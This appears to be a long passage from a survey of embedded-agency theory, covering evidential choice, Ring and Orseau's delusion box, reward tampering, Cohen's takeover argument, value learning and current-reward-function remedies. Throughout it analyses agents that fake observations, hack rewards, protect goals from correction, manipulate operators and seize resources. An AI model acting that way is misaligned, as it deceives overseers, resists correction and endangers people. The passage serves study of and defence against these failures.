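Under causal choice, the agent treats the twin's action as fixed, though unknown. If the twin cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c whatever c is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

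Under evidential choice, the agent treats its own action as evidence about its twin's. If the twin is certain to make the same choice, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so both copies cooperate. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s, so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. After its twenty matches, the robot thinks the other robot is equally likely to be a twin or to make the same choice only half the time, so s is 0.75. Cooperating is then worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2, so the robot cooperates.

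A defender of causal choice can reply that the agent's decision does not affect what the twin does. Whatever the twin does, the agent gets more by defecting, so it should not give up the extra payoff just to get evidence that the twin will cooperate. A defender of evidential choice can answer that an agent and its exact copy always act the same way, so the agent cannot get the payoff of 5 for defecting while its twin cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential choice is rational for embedded agents.

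The twins make a better case for this than the shutters do. The link between the shutter and the sun depends on the robot's habit, and it disappears once the robot changes that habit to exploit it. The link between the twins survives a change of rule, because if one copy adopts a new rule, the other does too. But the argument for cooperating depends on the agent's estimate of s, and an agent that overestimates its resemblance to a stranger will cooperate and get 0.

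A designer can also easily build the wrong kind of choice into an agent by accident. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the Self-AIXI paper leaves the weights of the policies unchanged when the agent considers an action. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI a causal chooser, although the rest of the paper suggests an evidential one.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Two copies that always defect never see what happens when one cooperates, so each could go on believing that the other would exploit its cooperation. Convergence to an equilibrium based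 on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions.

### Hardware, computing limits and upgrades

An agent that predicts its own actions can expect to choose badly after an hour next to a magnet. This belief is about a sequence of actions, so the agent can hold it without locating the processor that produces them. A universe program could simulate the laboratory and the processor on the bench, but a shorter program might predict the same actions without simulating a processor. The predictor's own memory and calculations have no location either, and the formula still assumes that the stored history is correct.

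Computation also remains unlimited, since a reflective agent can query its oracle as often as it likes before acting. Limit-computability does not change this, because there is no bound on how long the approximations take to settle, and a robot that has to catch a falling cup cannot wait indefinitely.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent makes itself more capable and uses the new abilities to improve itself further. The agent could learn to predict that it will act better after an upgrade, but the theory does not explain why its actions would improve. A real agent deciding whether to install a faster processor needs to know how its choices depend on its processor, but a reflective oracle returns the same answers whichever processor is installed.

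## Reward and task inputs that the agent can rewrite

An agent that predicts its own actions perfectly may still rewrite the inputs that define its success. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represent every way of doing this with one imaginary device, the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's input, and the agent controls what the box does to the signal.

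AIXI can plan to use such a box because the box changes percepts before they reach the agent. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to a LessWrong entry (2020). Ring and Orseau also gave the box to three agents that receive no reward.

### The delusion box

In this model, the inner environment is everything in the world except the box. The agent's action in each cycle has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and the other is a program d for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

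o = d(oᵉ).

At first, the program d passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that always outputs a reward of 1, or one that shows a clean floor whatever the camera records. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nobody there can read it and punish the agent for it. The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the existence of a box whatever probability their argument needs.

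All four agents plan like AIXI, by averaging over the environments that fit their history. They differ in what they maximise and in how much weight they give to its timing.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The rewards in its input over a fixed number of cycles | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Fabricates the observations |
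| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Makes its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its history has ruled out by a distant cycle | Does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they can. The reward-seeker's case is close to a proof. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and r the average reward the agent expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as possible. If there is no box, they assume that trying to use one earns nothing and that ordinary work earns the maximum reward of 1. Using the box is then worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

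P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 2/3 for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9. An agent that already earns a lot has less to gain from cheating, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists.

A realistic agent would probably try the box much earlier. Suppose a robot has 100 cycles left, receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, and needs one cycle to try the box. If the box works, the robot receives 100 in total. If it doesn't, the robot loses one cycle's reward and receives 49.5 instead of 50. Trying the box is then worthwhile as soon as P exceeds about 1%.

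Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that requiring such a proof would not keep the agent away from the box. The agent's utility is the number in its input, and the box does increase that number.

### A task without a reward

The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel. Its own code checks its observations and gives a utility of 1 when they meet some condition, which can happen only once. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success.

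Suppose engineers want a robot to raise a flag on a roof, and they define success as three camera frames in a row that show the flag flying. Actually raising the flag takes 10 actions, including the time for the three frames, so it is worth 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. With the box, the robot can fabricate the frames in three cycles, which is worth P · 2^(−3), or P/8. The robot uses the box when P is above 1/128, because P/8 then exceeds 1/1,024.

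In general, if the goal takes f fabricated observations or n real actions, the threshold is 2^(f − n). A job that takes 20 real actions but still only three fabricated frames has a threshold of about 1 in 131,000, so the box becomes more tempting as the task gets harder. If the honest way is as fast as fabrication, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat.

Stricter tests don't necessarily help. If the engineers demand ten frames instead of three, the fabrication and the honest way both take seven more cycles, so the threshold remains 1/128. A second camera doesn't change the threshold either if its pictures also pass through the box, because the box can fabricate both pictures in the same cycle.

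Removing reward therefore doesn't solve the problem if the agent can still write to its task channel, the part of the input on which the designers define success. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a robot that should put an apricot on a plate. The designers intend this to be the only way to produce the percept that counts as success, but a capable robot would find others, such as changing what its sensors report when someone presses the approval button. The designers could instead define the goal on the state of the world itself, but the agent would then need a model of that state.

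The deluded reward-seeker can keep watching the world through its camera, because it has to falsify only one number. The goal-seeker and the agent that wants to predict its observations both have to replace those observations, which blinds them to the real world. Ring and Orseau think these two agents resemble human drug users more closely than the reward-seeker does.

### Prediction and knowledge

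The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It keeps making errors on inputs from the real world, but it can always predict a box that prints only zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will discover the box before it learns to predict the world. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors on an environment with prior weight w, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has weight 2^(−1000), learning it may take about 1,000 errors. All environments with a box might have a combined weight of 2^(−20), which suggests that the agent needs only about 20 errors to learn that it has one.

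These numbers make the argument look more rigorous than it is. Errors also rule out environments that contain boxes, so boxes are not guaranteed to dominate the remaining weight after 20 errors. But the conclusion requires only that the agent come to believe in the box while the world can still surprise it.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, seeks observations that it cannot predict. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit its history h, and only the utility at one distant cycle counts. Suppose 16 equally likely environments remain. If the agent sets the box to print zeros, it can predict the next observation and rules out no environments. If it opens a cupboard that has four possible contents, each found in four of the environments, it rules out 12. It might try the box a few times to learn that the box exists, but after that the box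 can only hide the rest of the world from it.

In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau warned against confusing the knowledge-seeking agent's aim with learning to predict all possible futures. An agent that aimed to predict all futures could jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a jump. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that for some horizon functions this agent's performance approaches the best possible by its own standard, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

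Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument seems weak. They show that the agent behaves as defined, which doesn't make it useful or safe. If it cannot predict how a dam will break, it has a reason to break the dam and observe the result. It might also get stuck on noise. The environments in this model are deterministic programs, so each toss of a fair coin rules out programs with about half of the remaining weight, and the agent can keep gaining information from further tosses. Orseau expected the agent to move on from any single source of information after a while, but it is not obvious what would make it leave a random one.

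### Code that the environment can overwrite

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the model can harm them. Orseau and Ring's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), took a first step towards changing this by letting agents rewrite their own code, which the environment could read but not alter. An agent could then "die" by turning itself into a program that no longer optimised its utility.

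LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a test for such agents. Someone offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it changes itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. A utility maximiser accepts. Suppose that it now gets a reward of 0.6 per cycle, that a genuine offer would give it 1 per cycle for all its remaining cycles, and that a false one would leave it with nothing. It should accept if the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. If the offer is false, the agent can't correct its mistake, because it can then take only the default action.

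*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) identifies when the ability to self-modify is harmless. The agent must foresee how a modification would change its later behaviour and judge the resulting future by its current utility function. Suppose a robot whose utility is the number of screws it sorts could rewrite that utility to be always 1. The change would look perfect under the new function, but a robot that judges by its current one foresees that it would sort no screws afterwards, so it doesn't make the change.

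This rule doesn't protect against the delusion box. A reward-seeker that keeps its utility function intact still acts to make the number in its input high, and it can use the box to do that without changing its own code.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can both read and write the agent's code. The agent proposes its next code as a third part of its action, but the environment determines which code is installed and returns the result in the next percept. The code is therefore part of the inner environment, but an infinitely fast device outside that environment still runs it.

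The planning rule has to change too. AIXI fills in the best available action for every future cycle. A modifiable agent fills in the action that the code installed at that time would choose:

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h a) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))].

Here h′ is the history after the observation o, w is the weight that the horizon function gives to that cycle, and c is the code that the observation reports. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can foresee that it will act badly after someone overwrites its program. But it relies on percepts that report its complete code correctly in every cycle, and a robot with a damaged memory may not get such a report.

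### Survival as a by-product

Ring and Orseau add an agent whose only aim is to survive. Its utility is 1 in each cycle when its code matches its original code, and 0 otherwise. Exploration can help this agent recognise threats, but it can also teach the agent to stop exploring too soon. Suppose that whenever the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its program for one cycle and then restores it. Once the agent gives this pattern enough weight, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent will not find out.

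The survival agent generally has no use for the delusion box, since fabricated inputs tell it nothing about threats to its code. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeker with a box behaves in the same way as this agent, apart from using the box. They prove it for a special case, under these conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton, which always takes the same action and makes the box print a reward of 0.
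- The agent can falsify its reward without losing any information, including information about the true reward.
- The agent already knows the true environment and acts optimally in it.

While the original program is running, it sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. Maximising total reward is therefore the same as maximising the number of cycles the program survives.

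Suppose a robot with a box could either sort screws in a busy workshop, where it has a 1% chance per cycle of losing its program, or sit in a locked cupboard, where the chance is 0.1%. Over 100 cycles, it can expect about 63 rewards in the workshop and about 95 in the cupboard. The true reward for sorting screws no longer affects the choice, because the box gives the maximum reward in either place. Hutter suggested in 2003 that a concern for survival would probably keep AIXI from hacking its rewards. In this model, the agent hacks its rewards and then values survival because surviving lets it keep receiving them.

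Much depends on the first condition. If the program that replaced the agent left the box printing 1s, the rewards would continue and the original agent would have no reason to avoid being replaced. An agent that could lock the box into printing 1s forever might do that instead of protecting its code. Real damage also doesn't always turn a program into a simpleton. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to converge to the same behaviour as one that already knows the environment, but they don't prove it.

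The other agents find it harder to survive while deluded, because their delusions blind them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Otherwise, it might pursue its goal honestly, unless doing so is too dangerous. The conflict between delusion and survival is mild for the robot with the flag, because it needs to be blind for only three cycles.

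The prediction-seeker needs to stay blind to real observations. If a simpleton replaced it and let them through, its predictions would start to fail, so it has a reason to survive. But to watch for threats, it has to observe the world, which causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton would not choose informative experiments. Ring and Orseau argue that it never becomes a mere survival agent, because staying alive and intelligent while shut off from the world would teach it very little.

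### The message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau assume that their agents come to believe in the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how an agent might reach a similar belief from ordinary experience. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. When people send it a large reward because something in the world has satisfied them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward did, and no observation can refute this.

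In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the problem by imagining a magic device whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. This removes the usual worry that the designers have chosen a bad measure, because the number on the screen is always right.

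The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the screen. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been equal, so both models fit the history equally well. The agent can test the models by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward then becomes 1 whatever the screen shows, which rules out the distal model. The agent has now learned that it can get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

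Cohen's argument needs six assumptions, which in brief are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that distinguish the models are cheap.
5. Some sequence of the actions open to the agent would let it gain enough power to secure its reward.
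6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at a game if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the experiment. Suppose the agent thinks the proximal model has a 1% chance of being right and now earns 0.6 per cycle. It gives up one cycle's reward to run the experiment. If the proximal model is right, the agent can earn 1 in every later cycle, a gain of 0.4. The expected gain is 0.004 per later cycle, so the experiment is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 150 of them. If the agent gives the proximal model a one in a billion chance, it needs to care about more than 1.5 billion later cycles.

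Under the last two assumptions, tampering leads to catastrophe. A card in front of the lens works only until someone removes it, so a far-sighted agent would try to control everything that might interfere with the camera, including people. No level of security would be enough, because raising the chance of permanent reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% still increases the agent's expected total. Cohen argues that the agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, while people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

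### Where the argument might fail

The third assumption is false for many existing systems, as Cohen acknowledges. "I get a reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than the proximal model, which includes a planet and a computer on which somebody evaluates the game. A chess program that considered both would be right not to use any moves to test the proximal model. Cohen expects this protection to disappear in agents that already need a detailed model of computers and cameras for their work, because the proximal model then requires only a few extra bits.

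Designers might try to restore the bias by showing the agent examples of tampering and pressing a button that marks these rewards as invalid. But the agent can add the button to its proximal model, which becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button". This makes the model longer, and enough exceptions might make it so long that the agent gives it little weight. Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work.

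A deeper objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. One of the podcast's hosts raised it with Cohen, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. A breeder who always keeps the puppy that does best at a task will end up with dogs that are good at it, but the dogs need not know or care how they were chosen. Reinforcement learning may likewise select for behaviour that earns reward without creating an agent that wants reward.

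Cohen replies that this account is incomplete for an agent that has to succeed in a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent needs some observation, such as the score, to learn what counts as success in each game. That observation is part of the physical world, and the agent may be able to tamper with it. For example, an assistant that learns its goal by listening for "perfect, that's great" could tamper with the microphone.

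This reply shows that such an agent must use the score, but not that it must value a fake one. A player who wants to win fairly also reads the score to find out what the game rewards, but would see no point in painting a higher number on the screen. In games that offer no way to cheat, this player behaves just like one who only wants a high score, so training on those games can't distinguish the two. Cohen would describe the fair player as an agent with a very strong bias towards the distal model. The dispute is therefore about how often training produces such a bias, which experiments on trained systems could partly answer. Even an agent indifferent to reward might seize the reward button to stop further training from changing what it does care about.

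Evolution seems to be a counterexample to Cohen's view, because it selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have lived. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough to shape human motives. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before they occurred. This is a reason to expect faster selection for reward-seeking, but the correction depends on the designers including such situations and scoring the fake reward as a success.

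The podcast's hosts also wondered why an agent would bother to take over the world when it could set its own reward memory to the maximum. Cohen's answer resembles Ring and Orseau's result about survival. An agent that only changed its memory would expect people to notice and switch it off the next day, so it would have to prevent that too. By the same reasoning, he doubts a moderately capable agent would try anything conspicuous, because it would expect to fail and lose its future rewards. This assumes the agent judges its chances well, and one that overestimated them could still do a lot of damage.

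Cohen also doesn't think that other AI systems could be relied on to stand guard. If they are reward-maximisers too, the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum rewards for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He thinks that rewarding one agent for thwarting another would be unstable, because the first mistake by either could give the other a lasting advantage. The argument only covers guards that would tamper with their own rewards if they could, so it doesn't apply to a guard for which one of the first four assumptions fails.

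The most direct way to defeat the argument is to shorten the agent's horizon. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would not risk one of them to test an unlikely hypothesis, and an agent with an hour-long horizon would find it hard to take over the world in that time. But Cohen points out that such an agent might break the clock that ends the hour. He proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator who asks questions and gives rewards. The agent cares only about rewards that arrive before the door opens, and a detector ends the episode early if information might be leaking out. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but it would have nothing to gain from what the operator did after leaving. The drawback is that people can benefit from the agent's work only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room.

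Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI might seek power whatever kind of reward its creators gave it, and Wyeth and Hutter cite this as a reason to look beyond reward. They extend AIXI to a broad class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has such a utility function. If the function depends on camera frames, an agent that can fabricate the frames can satisfy it without raising the flag.

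## Goals defined on the world instead of on the input

Faking camera frames would be pointless for the robot with the flag if its goal were about the flag itself. A smaller example makes it easier to see what such a goal requires. A program plays a board game against a human opponent on a remote server. When the game ends, the server stores the result in a record and sends the program a message with the stored result. The designers could give the program any of these goals:

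- **Input goal:** the message "win" arrives.
- **Record goal:** the server's record contains "win".
- **Game goal:** the players make a legal sequence of moves on the server that ends in a win for the program.

The program might really win. It might lose, then break into the server and change the record to "win" before the message goes out. Or it might lose and leave the record alone, but alter its own input line so that every result arrives as "win".

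| Event | Input goal | Record goal | Game goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real win | Met | Met | Met |
| Edited record | Met | Met | Not met |
| Altered input line | Met | Not met | Not met |

Suppose the program wins 60% of its games by playing well. Editing the record works 90% of the time and altering the line works 99% of the time, but either takes so much effort that the program loses the real game. A program with the input goal alters the line, and one with the record goal edits the record. Only a program with the game goal plays well, because both kinds of cheating are worth 0 under that goal.

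The goals also require different models of the world. For the input goal, the program only has to predict the messages it receives. For the record goal, its model must contain a record distinct from the message. For the game goal, the model must contain the board, the rules and a real opponent. The program can't confirm a win just by checking the moves it has received, because they arrive over the same line as the result. If it altered the line, it could feed itself a legal, winning game against an invented opponent. The goal therefore has to refer to the moves on the server, which the program can only infer.

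Even the game goal leaves out things people care about. A program that threatened its opponent into playing badly would still meet it.

### A Cartesian agent with goals about the world

A Cartesian agent can have any of these goals. AIXI uses only the output of its environment programs, but those programs also have work tapes, and a variant of AIXI could compute its utility from what is on them. If an environment program simulates the server, the agent's utility could depend on the simulated board. The agent would still be outside its world, but it could care about events it never observes. It could even value Dai's life insurance. Preference solipsism is therefore a fault in AIXI's goal, and fixing it doesn't require an embedded agent.

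A critic can object that such an agent may confuse changing the world with changing its view of the world. As with Cohen's distal and proximal models, a history without tampering doesn't distinguish the result from the message, and the shortest program may use a single variable for both. In that program, altering the line changes the result itself, so the agent would cheat while believing it was winning.

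Different programs can also represent the same board differently. One might store 64 squares, another a list of moves, and a third the charges in the server's memory chips. A utility function has to identify the game in all of them. A proposal therefore has to remove the agent's motive to alter its input, protect the goal, which is itself stored somewhere, and specify who identifies the board when the agent's model changes.

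### Learning the goal from evidence

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents based on reinforcement learning will often work at cross-purposes to people, because maximising expected reward is not a human goal. He proposed value learners, which start out uncertain about their utility function and learn it from evidence. The designers specify what counts as evidence. A value learner rates an action a by

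Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h),

where h runs over the complete histories that might follow and U over the possible utility functions.

An online critique, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates Dewey's formula with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can ask which, at a small loss of utility. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and asking subtracts 0.05. If the drone scores deliveries by its present goal, which is undecided between the two places, either one is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so asking only loses 0.05. Dewey's formula uses the probabilities that the drone will have at the end. Asking first is then worth 0.95, so the drone asks.

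The critique also notes that the inner sum is a fixed utility function over histories. Whether the agent has a motive to cheat therefore depends on the rule for evidence, P(U | h). Suppose the game-playing program doesn't know whether its owner prefers quick wins or long, instructive games, and treats the owner's praise as evidence. If praise counts regardless of what caused it, the program might gain by manipulating the owner into preferring quick wins. The critique suggests asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it has positive expected utility, the design is flawed.

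One repair is to have the agent predict changes to its goal using a model in which its actions cannot influence them. This removes its motive to influence those changes, but the model would be wrong, and the critique calls using it "a sort of weird doublethink". In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when agents that learn their values have this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

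Dewey's model can't represent physical damage to the goal, because it treats updating the goal as an abstract calculation. Approximations can also give a planner a reason to rewrite its own program for the worse. A planner that looks ten moves ahead would prefer its successor to look only nine moves ahead on the next turn, then eight, because otherwise the successor would take into account moves that the present planner ignores. Value learning also leaves the designers with the problem of locating the board. Dewey's utility functions take actions and percepts as their input, so each of them has to recognise a real win from that history alone.

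### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to define an agent's goals on the world. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model's internal states. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

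Where AIXI averages over all programs, Hibbard's agent picks the program q that best combines a high probability for the history h with a short length. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of q's internal states. If the connection fails near the end of a game, the program might give itself a 30% chance of having won. Altering the line would make "win" arrive, but a model that includes the alteration would still put the chance at 30%. The program gains nothing.

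Hibbard works through a case in which the agent would lose by deluding itself. A variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently replaces its observations with made-up ones, the average falls to 0.5. In his other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees, and a 1% chance of disruption at each step makes old observations unreliable. There too, the agent does better if it leaves its observations unaltered.

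In both examples, the agent has a reason to observe the world only when doing so is useful. In the four-step case, one accurate observation after each change is enough, so the agent could delude itself on the other three steps without losing utility. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations. It would then have no reason either to keep its input accurate or to falsify it. He also says that his argument rests on examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

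Finding the right variable is harder. Designers can describe chess completely in advance, so a utility function can refer directly to the board. They can't describe the physical world completely, so Hibbard has them write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent matches to something in its learned model. A specification like "the place where the result is stored" might match the server's record, a backup copy or the screen in front of the opponent. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe them. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he explains that the utility function must take the entire history as input at every step, because the model does. A new observation can therefore change how the agent judges games it has already played.

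Hibbard also proves that his agent, like the screw-sorting robot, won't rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The second assumption excludes an embedded agent whose goal is stored in a file that other people can edit.

### Diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and lets the reward function change while the agent is running. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the things those decisions can affect, and the rewards. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. For a program with the input goal, one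 path runs from its action through the board to the message, and another runs through the input line. The second path means the program could have a motive to influence the input line. It doesn't establish that the program has one, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The program does the first if it rewrites the code that scores its games, and the second if it alters the line so that the code receives false results. Their remedy for the first is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. At each time k, the agent:

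1. reads the reward function now installed, Rₖ;
2. simulates the states that each plan would lead to;
3. scores all of those states with Rₖ, even those at times when a different function may be installed;
4. takes the first action of the best plan;
5. starts again at the next step with whatever function is installed then.

A standard agent adds up Rₜ(Sₜ), scoring the state at each later time t with the function it has at that time, whereas this agent adds up Rₖ(Sₜ), using its current function throughout. It therefore expects no gain from rewriting its scoring code to give 1 for everything, just as the screw-sorting robot expected none from rewriting its utility function.

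The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees that it may later follow a different function. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking over the user's square corrects the function. The agent can also flip the reward for either object between −1 and +1 by stepping on special tiles.

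| Agent | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learner | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function agent that foresees changes to its goal | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current-function agent that ignores such changes | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Agent that learns the intended function directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

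The agent that foresees changes protects its goal from accidents, but it also protects a mistaken goal from correction. The agent that ignores changes plans as if it would control all its later actions. The same assumption makes AIXI return to the radioactive room, but here it makes the agent correctable. This agent has no motive to seek correction and can be corrected only because it doesn't avoid the user. It also wouldn't guard its reward function against a stranger. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

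The agent that directly learns the intended reward function treats the user's input as evidence, as a value learner does. It has an incentive to gather more of this evidence, which is usually good but might lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designers also have to specify how the evidence relates to the intended function, because the agent never sees the true reward and so can't learn the relation from experience. In a related design, the agent works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The designers then don't have to specify that relation, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

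### When the model's code for "win" changes

Current-function optimisation doesn't stop an agent from feeding its reward function false input. In principle, a reward function that takes the whole history as input could prevent this by rewarding only one successful policy. In a variant of the rocks and diamonds world, it would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But Everitt and colleagues point out that designers who knew the right moves could simply program them.

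They also consider Hibbard's approach of basing reward on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the game-playing program stores its belief about the result as two numbers, and the reward function treats the first as the probability of a win. A belief of (0.9, 0.1) then means that it has probably won. If retraining reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function now rewards losing, even though nothing has changed on the server or the input line.

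An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its model, or change the reward function to match the new model. An agent that ignores such changes has no motive to interfere with its model. But ordinary training can still reverse the numbers, so someone has to check that the reward function reads them correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that the belief states should be interpretable in principle, because the agent isn't tampering with them. They leave the problem of specifying a good reward function to others.

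Their results also require the reward function and the model to be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. If an opponent could read the program's goal file, the program might change the file to appear harmless. The privacy assumption restores part of the Cartesian separation, since a file on a real disk can be read.

### Screening experience before learning from it

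In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by the current goal into a working training method. Their agent first learns from data that contain no cheating. From these it builds a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the rewards still to come. Each later experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, is a possible change to what the agent values. When a reward differs enough from the prediction, the agent:

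1. makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it;
2. runs both resulting policies and scores them with its present reward model and value function, which it holds fixed;
3. keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well, and otherwise discards it and restarts the episode.

In one test, a robot should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner keeps returning for the bonus and pushes the box down. A copy of the agent trained on the bonus starts to do the same. The current reward model scores this behaviour low, so the agent discards the experience. When the bonus is at the top and doesn't interfere with the task, the agent keeps the experience. A simpler rule that discards every surprising reward does worse because it also discards useful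 information.

The check has to cover enough future training, usually 5,000 steps for each copy in the grid tests. Comparing policies before and after a single step fails, because behaviour changes only once the value function has begun to assign higher values to cheating, and by then the reward model rewards it too.

If the agent's scores are never off by more than ε, keeping an experience can reduce the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. With ε = 0.05, the copy with the experience might score 0.60 and the copy without it 0.58, when their true values are 0.55 and 0.63. The agent would then wrongly keep the experience and lose 0.08, which is within the limit of 0.10. The guarantee doesn't provide a way to make ε small.

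Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But a much simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial training and let the rest of the agent keep learning, did as well in five of them. Screening helped most clearly in a task with a forbidden shortcut and a supervisor who was present only half the time. Without screening, nine of the ten runs of that task did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, screening made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

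The method depends heavily on the initial data. Without any, it did no better than the ordinary learner. If the initial reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the screening preserves that mistake. The screening also doesn't protect the files that hold the reward model from physical damage or outside editing.

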